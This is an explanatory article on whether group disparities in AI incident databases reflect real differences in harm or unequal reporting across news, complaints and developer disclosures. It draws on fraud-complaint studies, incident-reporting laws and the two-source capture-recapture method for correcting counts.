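# Are Group Disparities in AI Harms Real or a Product of Who Gets Reported? Testing Incident Data from Several Sources

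## What incident counts measure and how under-reporting can create a disparity

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harming someone, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a face-recognition match sending the wrong person to jail, or a fraudster cloning a relative's voice. Researchers, regulators and journalists use these databases to judge how often AI does harm, and sometimes which demographic groups it harms most. The databases are incomplete because they only include events that someone has noticed and written about. This may not happen equally often for rich and poor people, or for speakers of different languages. A gap between two groups' incident counts can therefore come from unequal harm, unequal reporting, or both.

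Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and use an AI system equally often, and that each suffers 1,000 incidents in a year, so the system harms both at the same rate. News stories, complaints and company disclosures together bring 440 of A's incidents into a database and 320 of B's. An analyst who has only the database divides 440 by 320, gets 1.375, and concludes that the system harms members of A 37.5 percent more often. The whole disparity comes from the incidents missing from the database, 560 for A and 680 for B.

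An incident is one event that implicates an AI system in harm to a person or group, however many reports describe it. A report is a single article, complaint or filing about an incident. A source is a channel that yields a list of incidents: news media, user complaints or developer disclosures. Coverage is the share of a group's true incidents that a source, or all sources together, records. In the example, it is 44 percent for A and 32 percent for B. Epidemiologists, who face the same problem when they count disease cases from hospital and laboratory lists, call coverage "ascertainment." They call it "differential ascertainment" when coverage differs between groups, and "detection bias" when that difference distorts a comparison. Exposure is how much a group uses the AI system or is subject to its decisions, and it is the denominator of any harm rate.

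These quantities fit together simply. For each group,

> recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × coverage

Dividing by exposure gives the rate that an analyst can compute from a database. Dividing A's rate by B's then gives

> observed ratio = true ratio × (coverage of A ÷ coverage of B)

where the observed ratio compares the two groups' harm rates using recorded incidents and the true ratio compares them using all incidents. In the example, 1.375 = 1 × (0.44 ÷ 0.32).

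Low coverage does not distort the ratio if it is equal across groups. A database that held 5 percent of each group's incidents would still give the correct ratio on average, but one that held 4.4 percent of A's and 3.2 percent of B's would again give 1.375 when the true numbers are equal. Unequal coverage can also hide a disparity. If A suffers 1,000 incidents and B suffers 1,375, and the database holds 44 percent of A's and 32 percent of B's, it will contain 440 incidents for each group, and B's 37.5 percent excess will not appear in the data. The observed ratio is the product of the true incident ratio and the coverage ratio, and an analyst cannot separate these two unknowns using the counts alone.

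*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) splits raw counts into the same three factors to compare one year with another. A reporting bias that stays constant over time cancels out of a year-to-year ratio. In a comparison of two groups in the same year, the bias cancels only if coverage is equal for both groups, and it may not be.

### Exposure as the denominator

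Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", and in their main example the incident count rose while the estimated rate of harm fell. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. They estimated that the actual number of such conversations in the United States rose much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure, measured as the number of conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market. When Mengesha and colleagues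 simulated the uncertainty, they found only about a 59 percent probability that the rate of harm had fallen while use grew.

The size of a disparity between groups can depend on whether harms are counted per person or per use of a system. Suppose police run twice as many face searches on members of group A as on members of an equally large group B, and every search carries the same risk of a false match. Members of A then suffer twice as many false matches per resident but the same number per search. The per-resident figure is useful for assessing policing and the per-search figure for assessing the software. Correcting for under-reporting should change neither figure. Per-use rates usually cannot be calculated because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public for most types of AI harm.

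### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe coverage as the result of a funnel of six successive filters. An incident that fails any one of them never appears in the counts. The group differences in this list illustrate how each filter could work unevenly.

1. Detection: the harm has to be noticeable. A pedestrian whom a driverless car hits knows it at once. If a credit model marks down certain postcodes, the people who live there see a refusal and have no way of seeing that applicants with the same income elsewhere got the loan.
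2. Attribution: someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. A patient who shares a language with the doctor may hear that software misread the scan, where a patient who relies on an interpreter hears only that there was a mistake.
3. Recording: someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Office staff whose scheduling software underpays them have a personnel file. Couriers can lose their whole message history when a platform closes their accounts, and if most of the couriers are recent migrants, the gap in the record follows that line.
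4. Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach a person who will report it. Residents without legal status may keep quiet about a false face match sooner than approach an official or a journalist.
5. Capture: the database has to pick the report up. A story on a local Spanish-language radio station may never reach anyone who submits to a database run in English.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. When an insurer's pricing model costs each member of a group a little every month, there is a statistical pattern and no event to enter.

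Because an incident must pass every filter, a group's coverage is the product of its six pass rates, each measured among the incidents that passed the earlier filters. Small differences in these rates therefore compound. If B's incidents pass each filter 95 percent as often as A's, B's coverage is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, of A's, and the observed ratio is 1.36 even with no difference in harm. That disparity is nearly as large as the one in the opening example, but an auditor who inspected any one filter would find only a five percent shortfall.

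Mengesha and colleagues judge that incidents are most likely to be recorded when they are acute, dramatic and plainly AI-related, and when the victim is vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking. They judge that slow, diffuse harm to marginalised or remote populations is the most likely to go unrecorded. This rough account rests on reasoning, not on measurements of how often each kind of incident is recorded.

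Other industries have estimated what share of their incidents gets reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. When a database is that complete, under-reporting can distort a comparison between groups only slightly. If two groups suffered equal numbers of incidents and a database held 91 percent of the total, the most uneven outcome would be that it held all of one group's incidents and 82 percent of the other's, so the observed ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.22 at most. AI databases probably hold a far smaller share. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes incidents in the media and academic publications as "likely to be only a small subset" of all AI incidents.

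### The news databases

Two collections supply most of the incident counts that people quote. One, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers to submit material, which human editors sort into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents built from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 (84 percent) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors work passively, forwarding articles about incidents they come across, so which incidents get recorded depends heavily on what a hundred or so people happen to read.

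The AI Incident Database has grown since. Atherton (2026), one of its editors, reported 148 new incident numbers for May to July, up to number 1618, and by mid-November the home page showed numbers as high as 1828. Atherton warns that the lag between an event and its entry varies a great deal and that editorial projects produce pronounced clusters of entries, including one from Kosovo. A sudden rise in one population's count may therefore reflect only an editor's search for incidents involving that population.

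The other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of articles that touch on AI. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where harm could plausibly occur, and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a combined total of about 19,660. That total is not a count of harms, because that day's entries include a cryptocurrency exchange's new fund for encryption research and a speech in which the head of MI6 warned of catastrophic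 AI risks.

Both databases draw mainly on news reports, so they are largely one source, and Mengesha and colleagues think their underlying material probably overlaps substantially. Changes in news coverage also affect both. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain a share of the coverage while others lose it or come and go. Coverage of two groups that suffer different kinds of AI harm could therefore diverge even if the harm did not change.

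The scope of a single incident also varies. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 3,000 reports behind some 750 incidents. The database's editors group reports by hand so that a much-discussed event stays a single entry, but one entry can cover many victims. Incident 1824, for example, is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. An editor can record the whole scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family.

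The OECD monitor, by contrast, can count one event several times, because it groups articles about an event for four days and later articles are likely to start a new entry. Both ways of counting can distort comparisons between groups. A group whose cases stay in the news for months can get several entries per event in the OECD monitor, while a group in which one system harms many people may get a single entry in the AI Incident Database.

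### User complaints

There is no central public list of user complaints about AI comparable to the two news databases. Anyone may submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but it receives mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. The OECD is still developing an open submission process. Wei and Heim report that China has required providers of generative AI to open channels for user complaints since 2023, so the companies hold those complaints. In the European Union, people can complain to the authorities under Article 85 of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office can use its enforcement powers based on such a complaint. California lets members of the public report the most serious incidents through a state portal, which takes submissions confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.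 Researchers who want a list of complaints broken down by group will generally have to ask whoever holds it.

### What developers must report

The California portal was created under SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among these a breach or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent (Mayer Brown,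 2025).

A wrongful arrest or a biased hiring score will normally fall well outside these definitions, so SB 53 should produce very little data on disparities between groups. The reports would also be hard to use for that purpose. The statutory text at CounselStack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not who was harmed. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the certification company AI CERTs, although the state may release aggregated data from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as covering a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, with no requirement of public disclosure.

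Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to the harms at issue. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, within 10 days if someone has died. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, which are areas where people most often suspect unequal treatment. Article 55 also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards, and they find no mandate to pool or publish the reports.

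Sources disagree about when Article 73 begins to apply. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the core rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the postponement clause does not name it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly treats the reporting duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for a class of Annex I products. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the later dates for incident reporting as well.

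The later dates are the safer assumption for anyone who hopes to use the data. Until the rules in Section 1 of Chapter III that classify systems as high-risk apply, it is unclear which providers must report. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A hiring tool already on sale could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years. Some of the offices that would receive the reports were also not ready. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that oversee the Act as of June 2026.

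## How news coverage, user complaints and developer disclosures differ by group

In each of the three sources, a different party decides whether a harm is recorded. Harmed people choose whether to complain to a company or an agency. News stories appear when a journalist hears about a harm and an editor runs the story. Companies disclose harms when the law requires it or when their managers and lawyers choose to. These people leave out harms for different reasons, so a group that is underrepresented in one source may not be underrepresented in the others, or not to the same extent. The evidence is best for complaints, because one researcher compared the people who complained with lists of the people harmed.

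### User complaints

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) describes the steps between a fraud and an official complaint. The victim has to realise that something went wrong, which the buyer of a useless weight-loss supplement may never do. Many victims who do realise go to the company first and stop there if it fixes the problem. The rest have to know which agency to write to, find the time, and think it worth the trouble even though the benefit often goes to other consumers.

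Any of these steps can differ between groups, but complaint counts alone cannot be used to determine whether a group with few complaints suffered little harm or did not report it. Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had access to the customer lists of companies that had faced law enforcement action, which most researchers lack.

Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used nine fraud cases in which the authorities regarded every customer as a victim, so each customer list was also a list of the people harmed. Raval compared these lists with complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints from government agencies and the private Better Business Bureaus (BBBs). The frauds ranged from fake computer security scans to business coaching. The largest had more than 12 million victims and 4,271 complaints,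 or about one complaint for every 2,900 victims. The smallest had 1,801 victims and 259 complaints, or about one for every seven. Raval used addresses to place people in zip codes, and used each zip code's racial make-up in the census in place of individual race.

The analysis models two rates in each of 28,604 zip codes, victims per resident and complaints per resident. Both can depend on the zip code's racial make-up and on its income, education, age, unemployment, household size and urban share. A characteristic that raises both rates equally leaves complaints per victim unchanged, so what matters is the difference between its two coefficients:

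> change in complaints per victim = exp[(complaint coefficient − victim coefficient) × change in share] − 1

For the Black share of a zip code, the difference is about −0.94, so going from 0 to 100 percent multiplies complaints per victim by exp(−0.94), or 0.39, a fall of 61 percent. For the Hispanic share, the fall is 43 percent. Most zip codes are far from either extreme. The same formula gives a fall of about 38 percent between a zip code with no Black residents and one where half are Black.

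The result held in most cases when Raval analysed each one separately. In eight of the nine, complaints per victim fell by 49 to 88 percent as the Black share rose, and the effect was statistically significant in six. As the Hispanic share rose, complaints per victim fell by 38 to 73 percent in seven cases, and the effect was significant in five. The other two showed small rises, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large falls.

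The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Consumer Action's *Hardest hit consumers are underreporting fraud problems* (2018) quotes the study as finding that heavily Black areas were 44 percent less likely to complain, and heavily Hispanic areas 36 percent less likely, relative to victimisation. The abstract of the version published in *Marketing Science*, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2020), has the same conclusions but gives no percentages. It is therefore safer to treat 61 and 43 percent as estimates from one draft.

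#### Why raw complaint rates hid the gap

In several of the nine cases, majority-Black areas had far more victims than average, which raised their complaint counts even though each victim was less likely to complain. For example, Ideal Financial bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. In majority-Black zip codes, victims per resident were 162 percent above the national average and complaints per resident were 82 percent above it. Complaints per victim were therefore about 31 percent below the national average (1.82 ÷ 2.62 ≈ 0.69), although an analyst who had only the complaints might have concluded that these communities were unusually ready to complain. In the formula for an observed ratio, the true ratio of 2.62 multiplied by the coverage ratio of 0.69 gives the observed ratio of about 1.82.

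The same thing seems to happen across the whole database. In 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018, Raval found that entirely Black zip codes sent in 7 percent more fraud complaints per resident than zip codes with no Black residents, other characteristics being equal. Raval then weighted each zip code's complaints by its predicted ratio of victims to complaints, taken from the nine cases. After this correction, the implied fraud rate was 161 percent higher in the Black zip codes. For entirely Hispanic zip codes, the complaint rate was 47 percent lower, but the implied fraud rate was 6 percent higher. Raval advises caution about these results because they assume that the nine cases represent all fraud. Still, a correction of this size would be larger than many of the disparities reported from incident counts.

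#### Why victims in minority areas complained less

One possible explanation is that people did not know they had been defrauded or where to complain. Someone who has lost $2,000 on a business opportunity that never arrived knows about it and has good reason to find the right agency, so Raval compared cases with average losses above $2,000 to cases with losses of $30 to $110. If lack of information were the cause, complaints per victim should fall less in the high-loss cases as the Black or Hispanic share rises. With the Black share, they fell more, by 80 percent in the high-loss cases and 52 percent in the low-loss cases. With the Hispanic share, they fell by 47 percent in the high-loss cases and 76 percent in the low-loss cases. Raval rejects the information explanation for both groups, although the Hispanic figures seem partly consistent with it.

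Distrust of government did not explain the gap in complaints well either. In the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, 26 percent of Black and 31 percent of Hispanic respondents agreed that most government administrators can be trusted, compared with 24 percent of white respondents. If distrust were the cause, the gap should also be smaller for complaints to the Better Business Bureaus (BBBs), which are private. As the Black share of the population rose, complaints per victim did fall less for the BBBs (51 percent) than for government agencies (82 percent), but the mix of BBB and government complaints varied enormously between cases. In the Ideal Financial case, where the BBBs and government agencies received similar numbers of complaints, the declines were 63 percent for the BBBs and 70 percent for government agencies.

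Raval estimated that the Hispanic gap was narrower where more residents were born abroad, the opposite of what we would expect if language barriers or fear of immigration enforcement explained it. The estimate is imprecise because Hispanic and foreign-born shares tend to rise together. The Black gap appeared in both poorer and richer areas, at 61 percent where median household income was $30,000 and 66 percent where it was $100,000.

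The remaining explanation is low social trust, the sense that other people and mainstream institutions will not treat you fairly. In the General Social Survey, only 16 percent of Black and 17 percent of Hispanic respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 39 percent of white respondents. Raval calls the evidence for this explanation limited, and most of it comes from ruling out the others.

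*Examining the Paradox of Crime Reporting* (2024), an analysis of the US National Crime Victimization Survey, starts from the observation that disadvantaged victims often call the police despite distrusting them. Economically disadvantaged Black women were the most likely to report a crime. Disadvantage raised the chance of reporting among women and lowered it among men, so a breakdown by race alone could hide both effects. Crime reports may differ from consumer complaints because a call to the police can bring help within minutes, while a complaint about a $40 charge mostly helps later customers. Whatever the reason, an analyst cannot assume that a disadvantaged group is under-represented in every list.

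#### How far the result carries

Raval compared areas, and a victim in a mostly Black zip code may not be Black. The study also included only cases with at least 150 complaints, which ruled out frauds whose victims almost never complained. Its nine cases may therefore miss the worst under-reporting.

Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found weaker support for a racial gap in FTC-sponsored surveys of individual victims from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Latino victims were less likely to complain than others, but the differences across racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. More educated victims complained more. These results are limited evidence against Raval's, because only 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a BBB or a government agency. At that rate, a survey that found 500 victims in one group would have about 24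 official complaints from that group, and could easily miss a gap of 40 percent. Raval had thousands of complaints, but no individual-level data.

#### The direction can change with the agency

Census tracts that are at least 95 percent Black submitted twice as many complaints per resident to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, as tracts that are at most 5 percent Black. This finding comes from the CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract*, which covers nearly a million complaints from 2018 to 2020. But the whitest neighbourhoods complained about new loans at more than twice the rate of the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents, while credit reporting complaints came more from lower-income areas and communities of color.

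Both findings can be true because the CFPB counted complaints per resident, while Raval used nine cases to measure complaints per victim. Black areas may have more financial problems to complain about. But Raval also compared agencies directly, and the differences between them are hard to explain by harm alone. The table shows how complaints per resident change as a group's share of a zip code's population rises from 0 to 100 percent, with other characteristics held constant.

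| Recipient and topic | Black share | Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, all topics | +14% | −27% |
| BBBs, all topics | +63% | −45% |
| CFPB, all topics | +273% | +29% |
| FTC, finance only | +100% | +7% |
| BBBs, finance only | +146% | −40% |
| CFPB, finance only | +276% | +28% |

The finance rows are the useful ones for comparing coverage because people in a Hispanic area have the same financial problems whichever agency they write to. The true ratio should therefore be the same for all three agencies, and differences between the rows should come from coverage. Relative to other areas, heavily Hispanic areas are about twice as well represented at the CFPB as at the BBBs (1.28 ÷ 0.60 = 2.1). At least one of the two must therefore have unequal coverage, but this ratio is not enough to tell which. The agencies may also receive different kinds of finance complaints, which would weaken this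 reasoning because the disparity varies by product. Across all agencies, entirely Hispanic areas complained 42 percent more than others about credit bureaus and 34 percent less about credit cards.

A correction estimated on one complaint channel for AI harms should not be applied to another without checking. A group that is more likely than others to report a harm to a chatbot company's support inbox could easily be less likely to report it to a state's incident portal.

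### News coverage

A harmed person's case enters the news databases if a journalist finds it and can verify it. Coverage is more likely if the person has a lawyer, a court filing or a campaign group that journalists can reach, and if readers have heard of the company. People without these advantages can suffer the same harm and get no press coverage.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They warn that such databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world and, as Mengesha and colleagues also judged, probably under-record harms to less visible groups. Neither team estimates how many harms go unrecorded, and Raval's 61 percent can't be used as an estimate, because a journalist's reasons for passing over a story have little to do with a victim's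 reasons for not complaining. Researchers still use these records to compare groups. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work on how recorded AI harms vary with age, race, gender and political identity, but any such comparison omits harms that the news didn't cover.

If the press prefers to cover famous companies, its reports can show a gap between groups even if no journalist treats any victim differently. Suppose that groups A and B each suffer 1,000 incidents, and that the press covers 20 percent of incidents at famous companies and 5 percent of those at obscure ones. If 700 of A's incidents and 300 of B's involve famous companies, the press reports 155 of A's incidents (140 + 15) and 95 of B's (60 + 35). Press reports then show 1.63 times as many incidents for A as for B, although both groups suffered the same number. This could happen if A's members mostly use well-known chatbots while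 B's members mostly deal with screening software that a landlord bought from a small vendor.

An analyst can remove this distortion by comparing the groups separately within each type of company. Among famous companies the counts are 140 and 60, which matches the true ratio of 700 to 300. This does not correct for journalists who ignore B's victims within the same company. It also requires knowing which company was involved, and that information is often missing. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, such as scams, 1,706 have no named organisation that provided or deployed the AI system.

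Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to corporate filings. This concentration does not prove bias either, because these companies also have enormous numbers of users, and more use gives more chances for harm.

### Developer disclosures

Companies see many more complaints than the public does. In Anderson's surveys, 30 percent of fraud victims had complained to a seller or manufacturer, about six times the share that had complained to a BBB or a government agency. Complaints to companies may also have a smaller racial gap. In only one of Raval's nine cases was the drop in complaints as the Black share rose small (18 percent, and not statistically significant), and in that case 90 percent of the complaints had gone to the money-transfer firms Western Union and MoneyGram. One case is very weak evidence,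 but it is a reason to seek the companies' own files.

Companies could also do some of the analysis themselves. Raval points out that an online retailer has every customer's delivery address and a record of who complained, so it could reweight complaints by neighbourhood. An AI company with billing addresses could calculate complaints per user in the same way. However, every customer in the fraud cases was a victim, while most users of an AI system are not, so a low rate of complaints per user could again mean either less harm or less reporting. The company could only tell which if it can identify harm independently, for example from chat logs. Some people harmed by AI, such as a man wrongly identified by a face-recognition search, also have no account with the developer.

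Allmendinger and colleagues examined what companies disclose, using filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies must describe their material risks in these filings, those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on a check of 100 incidents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

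For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these (950), it disclosed that type of risk in neither filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk type in both, in 99 it added the risk type only afterwards, and in the remaining seven it dropped the risk type.

The half of incidents whose risk types were missing from filings differed systematically from the rest. Filings covered the risk types of 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but only 2 percent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation. The risk type was undisclosed in 41 percent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53 percent of those that harmed groups of people and 78 percent of those that harmed society. This pattern fits a rule written for investors, because a crash can lead to a costly recall or lawsuit,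 while a harm spread thinly over many people may cost the company nothing.

Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58 percent of incidents when they provided the AI system, but for 24 percent when they deployed someone else's. Employers, lenders and landlords are often deployers, so advance disclosure may be less common for the decisions where people most suspect unequal treatment.

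Companies now disclose more of the risk types involved in AI incidents, though often only in general terms. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For representational harms, which include incidents where a system demeans or stereotypes a group, it fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since. But a general warning that a company's AI might produce biased output counts as disclosure, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies that had already disclosed a risk type usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or made only unspecific changes.

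Analysts can't use the filings to count incidents by group unless companies state that a particular event happened and who was harmed. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. The sample also excludes most recorded incidents, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI is outside the sample, but it is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study's labels sort victims into individuals, groups, organisations, society and nature, but not by race, sex or age.

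Even with perfect demographic details, 33 incidents would be too few to detect anything but an extreme gap. Suppose that half of the 1,901 incidents had harmed group A and half group B, and that companies reported 22 of A's and 11 of B's, a two-to-one difference. If companies were equally likely to report both groups' incidents, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

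## The two-source test, step by step

Raval had a full list of victims for the fraud cases, but researchers rarely have one for the people an AI system has harmed. If they have two partial lists of incidents, they can use the incidents that appear on both to estimate how many each list misses. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, after ecologists who mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. An analyst can make the estimate separately for two groups to test whether the lists cover one group more fully than the other.

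### Why the overlap carries information

Suppose that news media report 200 of a group's incidents and that 60 of these also appear among user complaints. Complaints then cover 30 percent of the incidents in the news. If incidents in the news are as likely as others to lead to a complaint, complaints should also cover about 30 percent of the group's other incidents. The complaints include 300 of the group's incidents. If 300 is 30 percent of the total, the group suffered about 1,000.

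The 30 percent is a recapture proportion, the share of one source's incidents that another source also records. Here the news serves as a sample for checking the complaints, but the complaints can also serve as a sample for checking the news. Of the 300 incidents in the complaints, 60 are in the news, so the news covers about 20 percent of the group's incidents.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. If a group suffers N incidents, the news covers a share p of them, complaints cover a share q, and the two sources are independent, then the overlap should be about N × p × q. Therefore

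> (all news × all complaints) ÷ overlap = (Np × Nq) ÷ Npq = N

Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* derives this formula for two proofreaders who check the same text, where N is the number of misprints. Subtracting the misprints that at least one of them found leaves the number that both missed. For incidents, this is

> in neither source = (news only × complaints only) ÷ overlap

which gives 140 × 240 ÷ 60 = 560 for the group above.

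A recapture proportion does not depend on how much harm a group suffers. If the group's incidents doubled while coverage stayed the same, the news would include 400 incidents, 120 of them also in the complaints, and the proportion would still be 30 percent. The overlap therefore lets the analyst estimate coverage separately from harm.

### Where the method comes from

Wolter (1983), in *Coverage Error Models for Census and Survey Data*, traces this method, capture-recapture, to the 17th century and its modern development to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Sekar and Deming (1949), in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, applied it to births and deaths, some of which official registrars had missed. Hazra (2015), in *Estimating Hidden Events*, explains that they matched the registrars' list with one that investigators had compiled by going house to house. For 1945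 and 1946 in Singur, a rural area near Kolkata, they estimated more births and deaths than the two lists contained.

Sekar and Deming also saw that the same kinds of event might escape both lists, so they divided the data into small groups of similar events, for example by area, sex and age, estimated a total for each group and added up the results. Statisticians call this stratification. To test for unequal reporting, an analyst compares the group totals instead of adding them.

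Hammond, Smith and van der Heijden note in *Dual System Estimation Using Mixed Effects Loglinear Models* that stratified estimation is now routine in official statistics, and that the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of groups. An analyst who splits incidents by race, sex and age at once may therefore have too few incidents in each group to estimate anything well.

Historians have used news as one of the lists. Hazra describes a study of murders in South Carolina in 1877 and 1878 that compared newspaper reports with state archives. The study estimated that the state's major newspaper missed at least 30 percent of the murders, the archives at least 58 percent, and the two together at least 20 percent.

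In epidemiology, McCarty and colleagues (1993), in *Ascertainment Corrected Rates*, objected that researchers usually published disease rates without checking how many cases they had missed. They argued that all rates should be corrected for missed cases and presented a procedure based on capture-recapture. An ascertainment-corrected rate uses the estimated total number of cases as its numerator instead of the recorded number. Some later studies correct rates separately for each group. For example, *Population-based prevalence and incidence estimates of primary discoid lupus erythematosus*, a study of a skin disease in Manhattan, fitted separate capture-recapture models for each racial and ethnic group.

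The corrected rates for each group alone cannot establish whether coverage differs, because both rates are uncertain. *A Test for Differential Ascertainment in Case-Control Studies* (Sordello and Small, 2019) develops a formal test for a difference in coverage. Its model uses three lists, but the comparison of recapture proportions below needs only two lists and a few lines of arithmetic.

### What the test assumes

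Wolter, who worked at the US Census Bureau, set out the assumptions of the two-list method in unusual detail. The Bureau had reason to care about them, since it had faced more than 50 federal lawsuits over the completeness of the 1980 census. Applied to AI incidents, the main assumptions are these:

- The population is closed, so both sources draw on the same fixed set of incidents. They need to cover the same period and places and use the same definition of an incident. If the news list runs from January to September and the complaint list from April to December, only six months can produce an overlap. The estimated total for the year will then be 12.5 percent too high, even if incidents occur evenly through the year.
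- The analyst can match incidents correctly across the two sources. Each match that the analyst misses lowers the overlap and raises the estimated total.
- Neither list contains duplicates, invented reports or events outside the definition. Such entries lengthen a list without adding to the overlap, so they also raise the estimate.
- Both lists record the victim's group correctly.
- Incidents enter a list independently of one another. This fails if an editor searches for incidents involving one population and adds 30 at once. The analyst then has less information than the number of incidents suggests, and the test will produce too many false alarms.
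- The two sources are independent, so an incident's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the example of deaths in a conflict. A report to one non-governmental organisation should not affect the chance of a report to another.
- All incidents within a group have an equal chance of entering a given source.

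Wolter shows that the requirement of equal chances can be relaxed. Incidents can differ in their chance of reaching a source, as long as those more likely to reach one source are not also more or less likely to reach the other. For instance, journalists can favor incidents at famous companies if victims are equally likely to complain about famous and obscure ones.

An analyst can do a lot to satisfy the requirements on dates, definitions, matching and duplicates, but independence is harder to secure. If a news story prompts victims to complain, or if some incidents have no chance of reaching either source, the estimated total will be too low, and the analyst can't detect the error from two lists alone.

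### The procedure

1. Fix the period, the places, the definition of an incident and the groups. Merge the reports in each source into incidents, then match the incidents across sources.
2. For each group, count the incidents in both sources, in the news only and in complaints only.
3. Compute two recapture proportions for each group. Overlap ÷ all news estimates the coverage of complaints, and overlap ÷ all complaints estimates the coverage of news.
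4. Compare each proportion between the groups with a chi-square test. If any expected count is below about five, use Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on a large-sample approximation.
5. Estimate each group's total as all news × all complaints ÷ overlap.
6. Divide each total by the group's exposure to get a corrected harm rate. Divide one group's rate by the other's to get the corrected ratio, and compute an interval for it.

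The proportions in step 3 are easy to attach to the wrong source. If few of a group's news incidents appear among the complaints, the complaints are incomplete, whether the news list holds 5 percent or 95 percent of the group's incidents.

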